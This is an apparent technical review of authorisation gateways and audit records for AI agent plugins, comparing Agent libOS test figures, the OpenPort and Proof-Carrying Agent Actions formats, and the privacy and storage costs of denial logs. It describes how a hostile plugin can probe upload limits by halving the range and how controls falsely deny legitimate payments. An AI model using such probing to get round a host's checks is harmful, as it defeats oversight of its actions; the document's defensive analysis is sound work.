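The *false-denial rate* is the share of permitted requests that a host refuses. A strict host can look safe while making a plugin useless. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine. In a banking test, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The invoice plugin would run into the same problem with every new supplier.

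### What the Agent libOS figures measure

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on Agent libOS and reports no unauthorised effects and no false denials, each out of 119. Zhang also ran the tasks with simpler protection and with single parts of the runtime removed.

| Setup | Unauthorised effects | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
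| Confirmation step around each tool | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed rules for each type of tool | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Full runtime without its approval check | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Full runtime without separation between agents' memory | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Full runtime without limits on child processes | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The unauthorised-effect column counts effects that took place, and the other column counts permitted attempts. Neither shows how many forbidden attempts the runtime refused, so the 119 unauthorised-effect cases are not a count of blocked attacks. However, the same plans produced 20 unauthorised effects under each of the simpler setups, so the full runtime did stop some forbidden actions.

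Zhang wrote both the runtime and the tests, which used fixed plans instead of letting a model choose the steps. This makes the results repeatable, but the plans include only the attacks that Zhang thought of. Even if the 119 effects were a random sample, finding no unauthorised ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Removing the approval check led to no unauthorised effects either, so this suite provides no evidence that the check prevents any.

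The runtime also scored 100% for *audit completeness*, which Zhang defines as the share of completed effects that have a matching record. A task with no effects scores 100%, so a host could get a perfect score without recording any refusals. *Auditable Agents* (2026) has a broader measure, the share of all policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. For refusals, a tester can make 50 forbidden attempts and count how many left a complete denial record.

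Zhang treats the whole result as invalid if the outcome of an attempt is unknown or missing. This rule is worth copying because it keeps the test from counting a crash as a successful refusal.

### OpenPort and Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

OpenPort and *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) are two proposed formats for these records. OpenPort specifies a gateway between agents and an application. The gateway turns most requests to change something into drafts that a person can approve. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* proposes a common record for actions on many kinds of host, including some that can only observe.

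| | OpenPort | Proof-Carrying Agent Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | One short event for each decision or step | One bundle for each action, with its context, receipts and approvals |
| How it marks a refusal | Status `denied` and a reason code | `non_execution_proof` |
| Other outcomes | `success` and `failed` | Proof of full, partial or pending execution |
| Link to an approval | Identifiers for the draft, the execution and the person who approved it | A receipt with the person, the decision and the time |
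| Could the check have stopped the action? | Assumes that every request goes through the gateway | Records this for each action |

OpenPort's events are easier to search, and its reason codes come with advice for the agent. After `agent.rate_limited` it should wait, and after `agent.policy_denied` it should involve a person instead of trying again. But an action with the status `denied` can still happen later. In one sample event, an agent asks to delete a transaction immediately, and the gateway refuses but creates a draft of the deletion that somebody can approve.

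Wang's format is better for comparing hosts. If a host received information about an action only after it happened, the record is marked `observe_only`, so an auditor knows that the host couldn't have prevented it. This would help a company that runs the invoice plugin in two applications with different controls. But the bundles are larger, and hosts often can't fill them. In Wang's test of 96 action records across four kinds of host, only 51.6% of the expected receipts were present, partly because Wang deliberately included hosts with weak controls.

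Version 0.1.0 of OpenPort required an event for every allowed, denied and failed request, but Zhu and colleagues listed a test of that requirement as future work.

For a single host, OpenPort's event seems the better starting point. It would need the package digest, the rule's version and a line about the effect, which its minimum fields don't include. A company with several hosts should also add Wang's field that records whether the check could have stopped the action.

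The EU AI Act leaves the choice of format open. Zhao notes that the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027, but that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### The costs of detailed records

Denial records can expose private information even when they contain no secrets. They show whom the company pays, what each employee's agent tried to do and when. They may also keep a supplier's personal details for years after the payment. Deleting old records would break the hash chain, so Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive contents and erases only those when somebody has a right to deletion. This works only if the chain covers a digest of the encrypted contents instead of the contents themselves.

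A faulty plugin can also produce too many refusals to store in full. OpenPort's sample gateway accepts up to 240 requests a minute from one key and address. A worker stuck in a loop at that rate would make 345,600 requests a day, or roughly 350 megabytes of records at one kilobyte each. The host can store the first refusal in full and then count identical ones, but it should individually record every refused payment and every refused request for a secret. Zhu and colleagues allow simple totals for callers who haven't proved who they are, since otherwise any stranger could fill the log. If the host refuses to act when it can't write a record, a full log stops legitimate work too.

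Detailed reasons can also help an attacker. If the host replies that an upload exceeds the limit of 50,000 bytes, a hostile plugin will send 49,999. A vague code, like the `secret_unavailable` error for secrets, withholds the limit, but a plugin can still find it by testing which upload sizes succeed. If it halves the range each time, it can find any limit up to a million bytes in 20 attempts.

It therefore makes sense to hide the names of other plugins' secrets and private servers, but to give a clear reason when the plugin already knows the facts. Telling the worker that 6,200 euros doesn't match the approved amount reveals very little. Limiting attempts and alerting an administrator will probably help more against repeated probing than vague messages will.
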